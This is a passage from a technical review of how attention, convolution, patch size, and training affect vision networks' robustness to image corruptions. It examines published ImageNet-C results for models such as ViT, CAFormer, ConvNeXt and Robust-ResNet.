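With $\rho = 0.8$ and four equal weights, the variance is $0.85\,s^2$, so averaging removes only 15% of it. Gaussian noise is independent from pixel to pixel, but fog and brightness changes shift whole regions together. Blur removes detail, which averaging can't restore. If averaging is the main reason attention helps, attention should help more with noise than with blur.

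### What attention and convolution do to feature maps

Park and Kim measured smoothing in trained networks with a Fourier transform, which splits a feature map into patterns of different spatial frequencies. Low-frequency patterns are gradual changes across the map, and high-frequency patterns are changes between neighboring positions. Noise stands out most at high frequencies because natural images contain relatively little high-frequency signal.

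In a ViT trained on ImageNet, attention layers almost always weakened the highest frequencies relative to the lowest, while MLPs strengthened them, as did the convolutions in a ResNet. PiT and Swin generally followed the ViT pattern. The exceptions were the ViT's early layers, where attention strengthened high frequencies as convolution does, which is a reason to place attention late.

The variance measurements behind AlterNet's design show the same split, with attention layers reducing variance and convolutions increasing it. MLPs also increase it. Both sets of measurements were taken on trained networks, so they are only correlational evidence about robustness.

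*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that a softmax attention matrix is a low-pass filter, meaning one that weakens high frequencies, whatever scores go into the softmax. The theorem describes attention applied many times in a row, so it doesn't rule out Park and Kim's early-layer exception. A single application can increase the variance of the values. Suppose four positions hold the values 1, 0, 0 and 0. If two positions attend almost entirely to the first and the other two to the second, the outputs are close to 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the variance rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Park and Kim also note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a whole attention block is a low-pass filter.

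How much an attention layer smooths depends on its weights. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) splits the attention matrix $A$ for $n$ positions into two parts:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \Big(A - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big)$$

The first part gives every position the average of the whole map, and the second part contains only the differences between positions. If each position attends mostly to itself, nearly all of these differences remain. Too much smoothing can also be a problem. *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (2025) treats this as a limitation of ViTs and adds a complementary filter that preserves high frequencies.

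A drop in high frequencies is weak evidence that attention removes noise, because a smooth feature map can still contain a lot of noise. If every position gives 0.97 of its attention weight to the same token, the outputs are nearly identical and contain almost no high frequencies. But each output still has about 94% of that token's noise variance, as a shift shared by the whole map. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in FAN, DeiT and RVT, where most positions attended to the same few tokens. Under Gaussian noise, the set of important tokens could change completely.

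Convolution doesn't have to strengthen high frequencies either, since a 3×3 filter with nine equal weights blurs its input. Park and Kim's result describes the filters their networks learned. According to *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception* (2025), most earlier knowledge of how convolution treats frequencies also came from experiments rather than theory.

### Sensitivity to high- and low-frequency noise

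Park and Kim also tested how much noise of different frequencies reduces accuracy. They transformed random noise $\delta$ into frequencies, kept a narrow band with a mask $M_f$, transformed it back and added it to the clean image $x_0$:

$$x_{\text{noise}} = x_0 + \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(\delta) \odot M_f\big)$$

The ResNet was vulnerable to high-frequency noise and the ViT to low-frequency noise. Park and Kim trained both networks with the same kind of recipe, so augmentation probably doesn't explain the difference. But a ViT also differs from a ResNet in its patches and grid, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

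The ResNet's weakness doesn't simply increase with frequency. In an earlier version of this test, *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (Park and Kim, 2021) found that ResNets handled noise with a period of about 3 pixels well but were especially vulnerable at about 6 pixels. Park and Kim suggest that 3×3 filters average out the finer noise.

Results from networks that combine attention with convolution also suggest that using fine detail does not necessarily make a network less robust. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) tested four transformers on images containing only low or only high frequencies. All four had similar accuracy on the low-frequency images, but ConViT-B, Swin-B and Twins-SVT-L did better than ViT-B on the high-frequency ones. The paper credits ConViT's result to its convolution-like operation. ConViT-B nevertheless has a slightly better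 mCE than DeiT-B. Tian and colleagues made Swin-T much less sensitive to high-frequency noise by adding convolution to its feed-forward layers.

Adversarial tests fit the simple account better. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that ViTs resisted high-frequency attacks better than convolutional networks, and that adding ResNet blocks reduced this advantage. These results may not apply to random noise.

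### Where should the averaging go?

If convolutions amplify noise and attention averages it out, attention should come after the convolutions. Otherwise, later convolutions would amplify whatever noise is left. This would favor placing attention late in the network or at the end of each stage, as in AlterNet.

The argument is less certain than it sounds, because a convolution and a fixed blur are both linear filters and give the same result in either order, except near the edges of the grid. The order matters when the network also downsamples, uses nonlinear functions or computes its weights from the image.

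Downsampling is a reason to place averaging at the end of a stage. If a network keeps only every second position, some fine-grained noise turns into coarser noise, which later layers can easily treat as real features. Averaging just before this step removes much of the noise.

Averaging can reduce the effect of noise more when it comes before a nonlinear function than after it. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a mean of about 0.4 after ReLU, and later averaging can't remove that shift. Averaging four independent values before ReLU halves the standard deviation, which reduces the shift to about 0.2.

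In 2021, Park and Kim tested averaging without attention by adding a smoothing layer before each downsampling step in several convolutional networks. The layer had no trainable weights. It limited the range of the features and then averaged each 2×2 group of positions. This raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.9% to 78.9% and also improved its results on CIFAR-100-C. The result is stronger evidence than the frequency measurements because Park and Kim changed the network and saw robustness improve. However, averaging without first limiting the range made networks that normalize before each convolution perform worse, and AlterNet is built from a network of this kind.

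They also tried a single smoothing layer after each of ResNet-18's four stages. It helped most after stage 3 and least after stage 4, where the network already averages the whole grid before classification. Unlike the AlterNet experiments, this test changed only the position of the layer and not the number of layers. But it measured performance only on clean images, and the best position for a fixed 2×2 blur may not be the best position for attention.

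Guo and colleagues used corrupted images to test where token-aware average pooling (TAP) helps most in FAN-B-Hybrid. TAP averages every token with some of its neighbors before each attention layer, and the spacing of those neighbors is set separately for each token. Adding TAP to the first 30% of layers lowered mCE from 46.1 to 45.7, while adding it to the other 70% lowered it to 45.0. Guo and colleagues conclude that the middle and deep layers benefit more, but that group has more than twice as many layers. The improvement per tenth of the network was about 0.13 points in the early group and 0.16 in the later one, so averaging in the later layers was barely more effective for the number of layers changed.

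### Does averaging help more with noise than with blur?

TAP's results match this prediction. The table shows FAN-B-Hybrid's corruption errors, averaged within each group of corruptions. It also includes attention diversification loss (ADL), a training penalty that discourages different positions from attending to the same tokens.

| Version of FAN-B-Hybrid | Noise | Blur | Weather | Pixelation | mCE |
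|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.7 | 54.5 | 39.5 | 53.3 | 46.2 |
| With TAP | 35.5 | 54.6 | 38.8 | 48.9 | 44.9 |
| With ADL | 34.9 | 53.8 | 38.4 | 47.8 | 44.3 |
| With both | 33.4 | 53.0 | 37.5 | 46.8 | 43.7 |

TAP lowered the error on noise by 3.2 points and also helped with pixelation, but it made almost no difference on blur. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) found that low-frequency filtering also helped a purely convolutional network with pixelation. The network was trained to respond similarly to an image and a blurred copy of it, but its overall corruption accuracy rose by only 0.27%.

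Averaging doesn't explain ADL's benefit as easily. With ADL, each position in FAN-B-Hybrid attended mostly to itself, which should leave more noise in the output. But the error on noise fell by 3.8 points, more than with TAP. Guo and colleagues found that attention patterns changed less between clean and corrupted images with ADL. ADL may therefore have helped by making the attention weights more stable, although their measurements don't prove this.

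The transformed CNNs showed a different pattern, with the largest gains on blur, bad weather and low contrast. If those gains came from attention and not from the new augmentation, averaging can't be the whole explanation. Comparing ConvFormer and CAFormer on each corruption type would be a better test, because they differ mainly in their token mixers.

### Weights that adapt to the image

Park and Kim argue that attention works well because its weights depend on the image, not because it connects distant positions. Their evidence on distance is the CIFAR-100 experiment, which tested attention over 3×3 neighborhoods, 5×5 neighborhoods, and the whole 8×8 grid.

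The 5×5 version had lower training loss and test error than the global one. Averaging could explain why the 5×5 version was also more robust than the 3×3 one on CIFAR-100-C, because averaging independent noise with equal weights leaves 4% of its variance over 25 positions and about 11% over 9. Park and Kim describe no CIFAR-100-C result for the global version in this comparison, so it's unclear whether robustness keeps improving with larger neighborhoods.

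The experiment shows that long-range attention isn't necessary for good clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. It doesn't show that adaptive weights are necessary, because all three versions had them. As evidence that they are, Park and Kim cite MLP-Mixer, which uses the same mixing weights for every image and is less accurate than ViTs. But this compares whole networks. Replacing the 5×5 attention with a 5×5 convolution and keeping the rest of the network the same would test the claim more directly.

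Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison when they added different kinds of local mixing to FAN-B-Hybrid:

| Local mixing added | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 83.9 | 46.1 |
| Fixed 3×3 average | 50.4 | 83.6 | 45.6 |
| Fixed 5×5 average | 50.4 | 82.7 | 45.5 |
| Learned 3×3 convolution | 79.4 | 84.0 | 45.9 |
| Learned 5×5 convolution | 130.7 | 84.4 | 45.8 |
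| TAP | 50.7 | 84.3 | 44.9 |

The fixed 5×5 average lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points, but mCE improved slightly. Across DeiT's sizes, a drop of 1.2 points in clean accuracy would correspond to an mCE about 2.5 to 3.5 points higher. This suggests that simple averaging helps with corruption specifically. The learned convolutions helped less, even though they added 29 and 80 million parameters. However, most of these differences are smaller than the 0.9-point gap between the two published scores for the original network.

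TAP, which uses adaptive averaging, had the lowest mCE, but most or all of that gain may come from higher clean accuracy rather than special robustness to corruption. It lowered mCE by 1.2 points and raised clean accuracy by 0.4. Judging by DeiT models of different sizes, that rise in clean accuracy alone would lower mCE by about 0.8 to 1.2 points. Tian and colleagues also found no extra robustness when they made feed-forward convolutions adapt to each image.

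*Your Attention Matters* (Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of calculating attention weights in plain ViTs. In doubly stochastic attention, the weights each token gives and the weights it receives both add up to one. This limits the total influence of any single token, which ordinary softmax attention doesn't do. In sigmoid attention, the weights don't have to add up to one, so the output isn't necessarily an average.

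First tests with Gaussian noise showed little difference between the five types, so Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues switched to fog. For ViTs trained on clean images, the table shows accuracy on foggy images as a percentage of accuracy on clean ones:

| Attention type | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 75.6 | 51.5 | 81.8 |
| Doubly stochastic | 76.4 | 49.0 | 84.3 |
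| Sigmoid | 70.4 | 41.7 | 72.1 |
| Cosine | 72.0 | 51.6 | 74.5 |
| Linear | 76.3 | 39.1 | 76.3 |

Imagenette is a set of larger photographs in 10 classes. Doubly stochastic attention retained the most accuracy under corruption on two datasets but less than softmax on CIFAR-100, so limiting each token's influence doesn't reliably help. Sigmoid attention was less robust than softmax on all three datasets, but each type was tuned separately, and sigmoid's clean accuracy was also much lower on two of them.

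These are tests of plain transformers, so they don't show where a hybrid should use attention. We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests these explanations by moving attention within a hybrid, though one may exist. Kousar and Zia included corrupted images in their 2026 tests of MambaVision, but they changed blocks in a trained network rather than training new layouts.

### Flatter loss surfaces

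Training adjusts a network's weights $w$ to reduce its loss $L(w)$, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. A small change $\varepsilon$ in the weights changes the loss by approximately

$$L(w+\varepsilon) - L(w) \approx g^\top\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top H\,\varepsilon$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the loss and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix whose eigenvalues measure the loss's curvature in different directions. Where the slope is zero, moving the weights by 0.1 in a direction with an eigenvalue of 100 raises the loss by 0.5. With an eigenvalue of 10, the loss rises by only 0.05 because the surface is flatter in that direction.

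Park and Kim found that the largest eigenvalues of the loss Hessian, calculated on small batches of training images, were much smaller in a ViT than in a ResNet. AlterNet also had a flatter loss than ResNet early in training, and adding heads to a ViT flattened its loss. This fits Mao and colleagues' finding that DeiT-Ti had a lower mCE with more heads, although its clean accuracy also rose.

On CIFAR-100, the ViT had a flatter loss than the ResNet but was less accurate. Park and Kim attribute this to the ViT's many negative eigenvalues, which can make training harder because they mark directions where the loss curves downward. Larger datasets reduce the number of negative eigenvalues early in training, and Park and Kim think this is why ViTs do better on ImageNet. Their account can therefore explain both good and bad results for attention, which makes it hard to test.

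The Hessian also describes changes to the weights, whereas a corruption changes the image. The two are related because, if the first layer multiplies an image $x$ by weights $W$, adding noise $\delta$ to the image has the same effect as changing the weights by $W\delta x^\top/\|x\|^2$. But each combination of image and noise corresponds to a different change to the weights, while the Hessian measures the effect of a single change on a whole batch.

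Two networks can have the same corruption error and very different Hessians. If two successive layers have a ReLU between them, multiplying all of the first layer's learned parameters by 10 and dividing the second layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged for every image, clean or corrupted. But the curvature in the second layer's weights becomes 100 times as large. A flat loss therefore can't explain low corruption error by itself.

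Park and Kim found that strong data augmentation also flattens the loss. Since augmentation can lower corruption error directly, flatness and robustness can appear together without one causing the other. Training ConvFormer with sharpness-aware minimization, which favors flatter solutions, could test whether flatness explains CAFormer's advantage. If it does, the gap between the two models should shrink on corrupted images by more than the change in clean accuracy would predict.

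### Separating objects from backgrounds

Finally, d'Ascoli and colleagues hypothesize that attention helps separate objects from their backgrounds. This could help when blur or fog makes an object's outline less distinct, because a position on the object could still collect information from other parts of it. It would also be a reason to put attention in later layers, if their features represent objects more clearly.

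The evidence from d'Ascoli and colleagues is correlational. The attention maps with clearer outlines in later layers came from the transformed ResNet270-RS, but the gains by corruption type came from the transformed ResNet50-RS. The researchers say that a more thorough analysis is still needed.

Corruption can also disrupt the attention that this explanation relies on. Guo and colleagues found that Gaussian noise changes which tokens are important, which suggests that attention doesn't always stay on the object. *AR2* (2025) indirectly supports the idea that location matters. It found that corruption shifts the image regions that convolutional networks rely on, and it tries to repair the networks by making those regions match between clean and corrupted images. But those networks don't use self-attention, so this doesn't show that attention is better at finding objects.

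Images labeled with object outlines would allow a more direct test. Researchers could measure how much of CAFormer's attention stays within the object as corruption gets worse, then restrict attention to the object or the background to see how accuracy changes. They could repeat this with a version that has early attention. If late attention stayed on objects more reliably and restricting it to them reduced corruption error, that would support both the hypothesis and late placement.

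## Can a network without attention be as robust?

A network without attention can be as robust as a plain vision transformer. In 2022, researchers built purely convolutional networks that made slightly fewer errors on ImageNet-C than DeiT-S, with the same training recipe and about the same computation. Most of the improvement came from cutting the image into large patches, as ViT does. Attention can still improve robustness, since CAFormer is more robust than ConvFormer.

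### Adding parts of a transformer to a ResNet

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S and attributed DeiT's robustness to its attention-like architecture. The follow-up, *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, shares two authors with that paper and tests which parts of the architecture matter.

The experiments started with four versions of ResNet that use depthwise convolution. ResNet-DW keeps the usual block, which narrows the channels before the convolution. The Inverted version widens them fourfold instead. The Up and Down versions do the same but move the convolution earlier and later in the block, respectively. All four take about as much computation as DeiT-S and were trained for 300 epochs with DeiT's recipe.

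The four networks matched DeiT-S on clean images, at 79.6 to 80.0% against 79.8%. But their plain average errors on ImageNet-C were 47.7 to 50.1%, while DeiT-S had 42.8%. The researchers then made three changes:

- **Patches:** 16-pixel patches that don't overlap replace ResNet's stem.
- **Larger kernels:** The depthwise filters grow from 3×3 to 11×11, or to 7×7 in the Inverted version, where larger filters could make training unstable.
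- **Fewer activations and normalizations:** Each block keeps one nonlinear function and one normalization layer instead of three of each.

The table shows corruption error in per cent, so lower is better:

| Changes | DW | Inverted | Up | Down | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 49.0 | 48.7 |
| Patches | 44.3 | 42.5 | 43.9 | 43.8 | 43.6 |
| Fewer activations and normalizations | 49.3 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 46.4 | 46.9 |
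| Patches and larger kernels | 42.5 | 41.1 | 43.7 | 43.7 | 42.8 |
| Larger kernels and fewer activations and normalizations | 45.2 | 46.7 | 42.9 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Patches and fewer activations and normalizations | 43.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 40.7 | 41.7 |
| All three | 42.3 | 42.1 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 41.7 |

Patches alone closed about five-sixths of the average gap to DeiT-S. Clean accuracy fell by 1.2 to 2.1 points, so it can't explain the improvement. Patch size mattered a great deal. The average error was 46.4% with 8-pixel patches but 49.4% with 4-pixel patches, which was slightly worse than with the original stem.

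Large patches also make the grid coarser, because the first three stages all work on 14×14 positions. A stem of four small convolutions that shrinks the image by the same factor gave an average error of 48.0%, barely better than the original. The coarser grid is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. A 16×16 filter can average noise over 256 pixels before the network applies any nonlinear function, which might explain the benefit, but the paper doesn't test this.

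The paper describes larger kernels as necessary for robustness, but its results don't support this. Adding larger kernels to the other two changes left the average at 41.7%. Larger kernels did help networks without patches, though the paper shows the effect of kernel size alone only in a plot, where robustness generally improves as kernels grow and then levels off. The networks with patches and 3×3 filters did about as well as DeiT-S, so a network can reach that level without layers that connect distant positions.

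### How convincing is the lead over DeiT-S?

The researchers trained each of the four final networks three times. Average corruption errors ranged from 41.2 to 41.9%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points. DeiT-S has a single score of 42.8%, so the convolutional networks' errors are only about one point lower.

They also had an advantage because the researchers tried different design options and kept the ones that worked best, while DeiT-S had no similar search. In the Up version, keeping one nonlinear function raised the corruption error from 47.9% to 65.0%, while keeping a different one lowered it to 47.3%. The results are good evidence that a convolutional network can match DeiT-S on common corruptions, but weaker evidence that it can do better.

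On ImageNet-A, the set of difficult natural photographs, the final networks scored 11.8 to 14.0% on 224-pixel images, clearly worse than DeiT-S at 19.9%.

The paper also gives a different explanation for Bai and colleagues' distillation result, in which ResNet-50 gained little robustness from imitating DeiT-S. Without the three changes, the new networks also gained little from DeiT-S, with errors of 47.9 to 50.8%. With the changes, their errors were 41.0 to 42.4%, about the same as when they were trained without a teacher. The architecture seems to matter, as Bai and colleagues argued, but the important part doesn't have to be attention.

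### The score of 34.9

Yu and colleagues list one of these networks, under the name Robust-ResNet, with an mCE of 34.9, but that figure is almost certainly an unnormalized error rate. Read as an mCE, it would put the convolutional network far ahead of CAFormer, whose best mCE without extra training data is 42.6 on 224-pixel images and 41.7 on 384-pixel ones.

The clean accuracy, computation and other scores in that row match those of a larger version of the Down network in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*. The same paper gives DeiT-B a plain error of 37.9, and DeiT-B's mCE is 48.5. The plain error and mCE are 42.8 and 54.6 for DeiT-S, 41.6 and 53.2 for ConvNeXt-T, and 48.4 and 62.0 for Swin-T. For all four networks, mCE is about 1.28 times the plain error, which implies an mCE of about 44.7 for Robust-ResNet.

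| Network | Attention | Computation (billion operations) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-ResNet, large Down version | None | 17.3 | 81.6 | about 44.7 |
| ConvFormer-M36 | None | 12.8 | 84.5 | 46.5 |
| CAFormer-S36 | Late | 8.0 | 84.5 | 44.7 |
| CAFormer-M36 | Late | 13.2 | 85.2 | 42.6 |

Robust-ResNet is therefore as robust to corruption as CAFormer-S36, but it takes more than twice the computation. Its clean accuracy is almost three points lower, and it is unusually robust for a network with that accuracy.

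The paper doesn't mention distillation for this network, but it does describe re-parameterization, in which each large filter trains alongside smaller ones. Because convolution is linear, the filters can be added together into a single large one after training. Re-parameterization lowered the error from 35.6% to 34.9%. The larger networks also used ConvNeXt's training recipe instead of DeiT's, so their comparison with DeiT-B is less controlled than the one with DeiT-S.

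### ConvNeXt and Swin

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, changed ResNet-50 step by step until it resembled Swin without the attention. A newer training recipe raised clean accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8% before they changed the architecture. They then adjusted the number of blocks in each stage, switched to 4-pixel patches, depthwise convolution and 7×7 filters, widened the layers, and removed some activations and normalizations to produce the ConvNeXt family. They report only clean accuracy for the individual steps, so we can't tell from these results which step made the network more robust to corruption.

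ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T both have 29 million parameters, take 4.5 billion operations per image and start with 4-pixel patches. Swin uses attention within windows, while ConvNeXt uses 7×7 convolutions. These are the scores in Yu and colleagues' table, with ConvNeXt first in each pair:

| Training data and image size | Model size | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 224 pixels | T | 82.1 / 81.3 | 53.2 / 62.0 |
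| ImageNet, 224 pixels | S | 83.1 / 83.0 | 51.2 / 52.7 |
| ImageNet, 224 pixels | B | 83.8 / 83.5 | 46.8 / 54.4 |
| ImageNet-21K, 224 pixels | B | 85.8 / 85.2 | 41.9 / 42.0 |
| ImageNet-21K, 224 pixels | L | 86.8 / 86.3 | 38.3 / 38.0 |
| ImageNet-21K, 384 pixels | B | 86.8 / 86.4 | 43.1 / 37.8 |
| ImageNet-21K, 384 pixels | L | 87.5 / 87.3 | 40.2 / 34.5 |

Neither ConvNeXt nor Swin is more robust in general. When both are trained on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt has a lower mCE at all three sizes, and the gaps at sizes T and B are too large for differences in clean accuracy to explain. When both are pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, their mCE is about the same at 224 pixels, but Swin's is more than five points lower at 384.

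Part of ConvNeXt's lead at size B may also come from training, since Liu and colleagues' recipe is close to Swin's but not identical. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an mCE of 53.6 for a ConvNeXt-B trained with a PyTorch recipe, although its clean accuracy is 84.0%. This mCE is 6.8 points worse than that of the ConvNeXt-B in the table and close to Swin-B's 54.4. The two groups appear to use the same score, since Yang and colleagues give the standard ResNet-50 its usual mCE of 76.7.

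Adding small convolutions to Swin while keeping its attention also makes it more robust. Tian and colleagues did this to Swin-T and lowered its mCE to 54.1, within a point of ConvNeXt-T's.

### Comparing each network at its best

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared ConvNeXt and BiT (an older family of large ResNets) with ViT and Swin. Bai and colleagues had given both kinds of network the same shortened training. Pinto and colleagues objected to this because it made DeiT perform well below its best. They instead used published models, each trained with its own recipe and most pre-trained on ImageNet-21K.

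They found no clear winner. Their results don't directly settle the question for common corruptions, because they tested on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch (a collection of drawings), but not on ImageNet-C. They also used each network's own training recipe, which makes the comparison more useful for choosing a model than for isolating the effect of attention.

Pinto and colleagues tested whether attention makes a network use more than the easiest clue. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, and either part was enough to determine the label. After fine-tuning, they replaced one part with a random one. Replacing the photograph left every network with at least 95% accuracy, but replacing the digit reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level of chance. The transformers, like the convolutional networks, had relied on the digit and ignored the photograph, which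 was the harder clue.

They also tested reliance on backgrounds by placing objects on backgrounds from the same class or from a random one. Accuracy differed between the two by 2.9 to 3.6 points for ConvNeXt and 4.0 to 4.5 for ViT and Swin. Attention therefore isn't necessary for recognizing an object against a misleading background. This weakens the idea that attention is robust because it separates objects from their surroundings, although these images had no noise or blur.

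On images whose texture came from a different class than their shape, ViT-L scored highest at 47.2%, followed by ViT-B at 30.8%, ConvNeXt-B at 30.6% and Swin-B at 27.0%. Attention can't explain ViT-L's lead, because ViT-B and Swin-B use it too.

### How much do training and data matter?

Training can change corruption error by much more than replacing convolution with attention does. The table includes values from OpenCodePapers' *domain generalization on imagenet c*, a list of published results. For the patches, the table shows the average of the four ResNets, converted from plain error.

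| Change | Network | mCE before | mCE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong augmentation | ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 51.3 |
| Newer training recipe | ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 66.5 |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21K | ConvFormer-B36 | 46.3 | 35.0 |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21K | ConvNeXt-T | 53.2 | 52.3 |
| 16-pixel patches | Four ResNets | about 62 | about 56 |
| Attention in the last two stages | ConvFormer-S18 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
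| Labels for individual patches | FAN-B-Hybrid | 45.2 | 43.6 |

Strong augmentation with PRIME and DeepAugment combined gives an ordinary ResNet-50 a lower mCE than DeiT-S has with its usual training (51.3 against 54.6). DeiT-S might also improve with the same augmentation, so the result doesn't show that ResNet-50 is the better architecture. Heavy augmentation may also resemble some of the test corruptions.

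Training labels can also affect robustness. *Fully Attentional Networks with Self-emerging Token Labeling* (2024) used one FAN to label the patches of each training image, then trained a second FAN on both these patch labels and the usual image labels. This lowered FAN-Hybrid's mCE by 0.5 to 1.6 points, depending on model size, with almost no change in architecture.

*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that large-scale pre-training can make networks substantially more robust, but Wang and colleagues found that more pre-training data doesn't necessarily do so. Both can be right, since the benefit seems to depend on network size. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K lowered mCE by only 0.9 points for ConvNeXt-T but by 8.3 for ConvNeXt-L. For ConvFormer, the improvement grew from 4.2 points at the smallest size to 11.3 at the largest.

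How a network learns from the data also matters. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) compared two versions of the same ViT-B. The DINOv2 version, from a family of models trained on 142 million images, had an ImageNet-C error of 42.8. The Proteus version, trained to imitate a larger DINOv2 model using only ImageNet's 1.2 million images, had an error of 38.6. Proteus still benefited indirectly from the larger dataset, through the model it imitated.

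### Results since 2024

In newer comparisons, attention-free networks also do about as well as transformers, or better, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of attention. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) tested ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L on several kinds of altered images. On relative robustness, where higher is better, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.962 and Swin-L 0.957 for noise, and 0.735 and 0.720 for images without fine detail. ConvNeXt-L's lead was much larger on images that kept only the fine detail, at 0.800 against 0.659. These tests aren't part of ImageNet-C.

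*uTHCD-C* (2026) applied corruptions to images of handwritten Tamil characters. ConvNeXt had an mCE of 0.75 ± 0.03 and Swin 0.83 ± 0.07, both measured relative to an older convolutional network instead of AlexNet. The result is useful because it covers five training and test splits, but recognizing characters is very different from recognizing objects in photographs.

Yang and colleagues tested several small networks on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C. MambaOut, which uses convolution without attention, had an mCE of 60.0. Two hybrids, EfficientFormer-L1 and MobileViT-S, had mCEs of 73.7 and 88.8. MambaOut also had the highest clean accuracy, 94.1% against 91.6% and 85.4%, and the networks were trained differently. A small hybrid therefore isn't automatically robust, but we can't tell from these scores whether attention caused the hybrids' higher error.

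Yang and colleagues' method improves robustness without adding attention. Early in training, it finds the first-stage filters that respond most similarly to clean and corrupted images, then replaces the others with altered copies of those filters. This lowered the mCE of their ConvNeXt-B from 53.6 to 50.7, but its clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

Networks with attention still have the lowest errors on ImageNet-C. In OpenCodePapers' list, the largest DINOv2 model has an mCE of 28.2 and CAFormer-B36 has 30.8, while the best attention-free network, ConvFormer-B36, has 35.0. The DINOv2 model has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on far more data. CAFormer and ConvFormer are much closer to each other in size and training, although CAFormer's 30.8 is for 384-pixel images, and its mCE at 224 pixels is 31.8.

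### Attention can be unnecessary and still help

A single attention-free network that matches DeiT-S is enough to show that this level of robustness doesn't require attention. Attention may still help, and CAFormer's lead over ConvFormer suggests that it does.

The corrected scores allow a rough comparison between adding attention and redesigning the convolutional network. With re-parameterization, the small Down version of Robust-ResNet has an error of 38.1%, or an mCE of about 48.8. ConvFormer-S18 has an mCE of 51.7 and CAFormer-S18 has 47.4. So patches and the other changes have produced a convolutional network that is almost as robust as CAFormer-S18 with similar computation. But CAFormer-S18 is about three points more accurate on clean images, so attention may make it easier to achieve both robustness and clean accuracy.

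It isn't clear whether patches and attention improve robustness in the same way. Researchers could test this by training ConvFormer and CAFormer with their usual stems and with 16-pixel patches, using the same recipe for all four networks. If CAFormer's advantage disappeared with the larger patches, then patches probably provide the same benefit as attention. If the advantage stayed the same, a hybrid could gain from using both.
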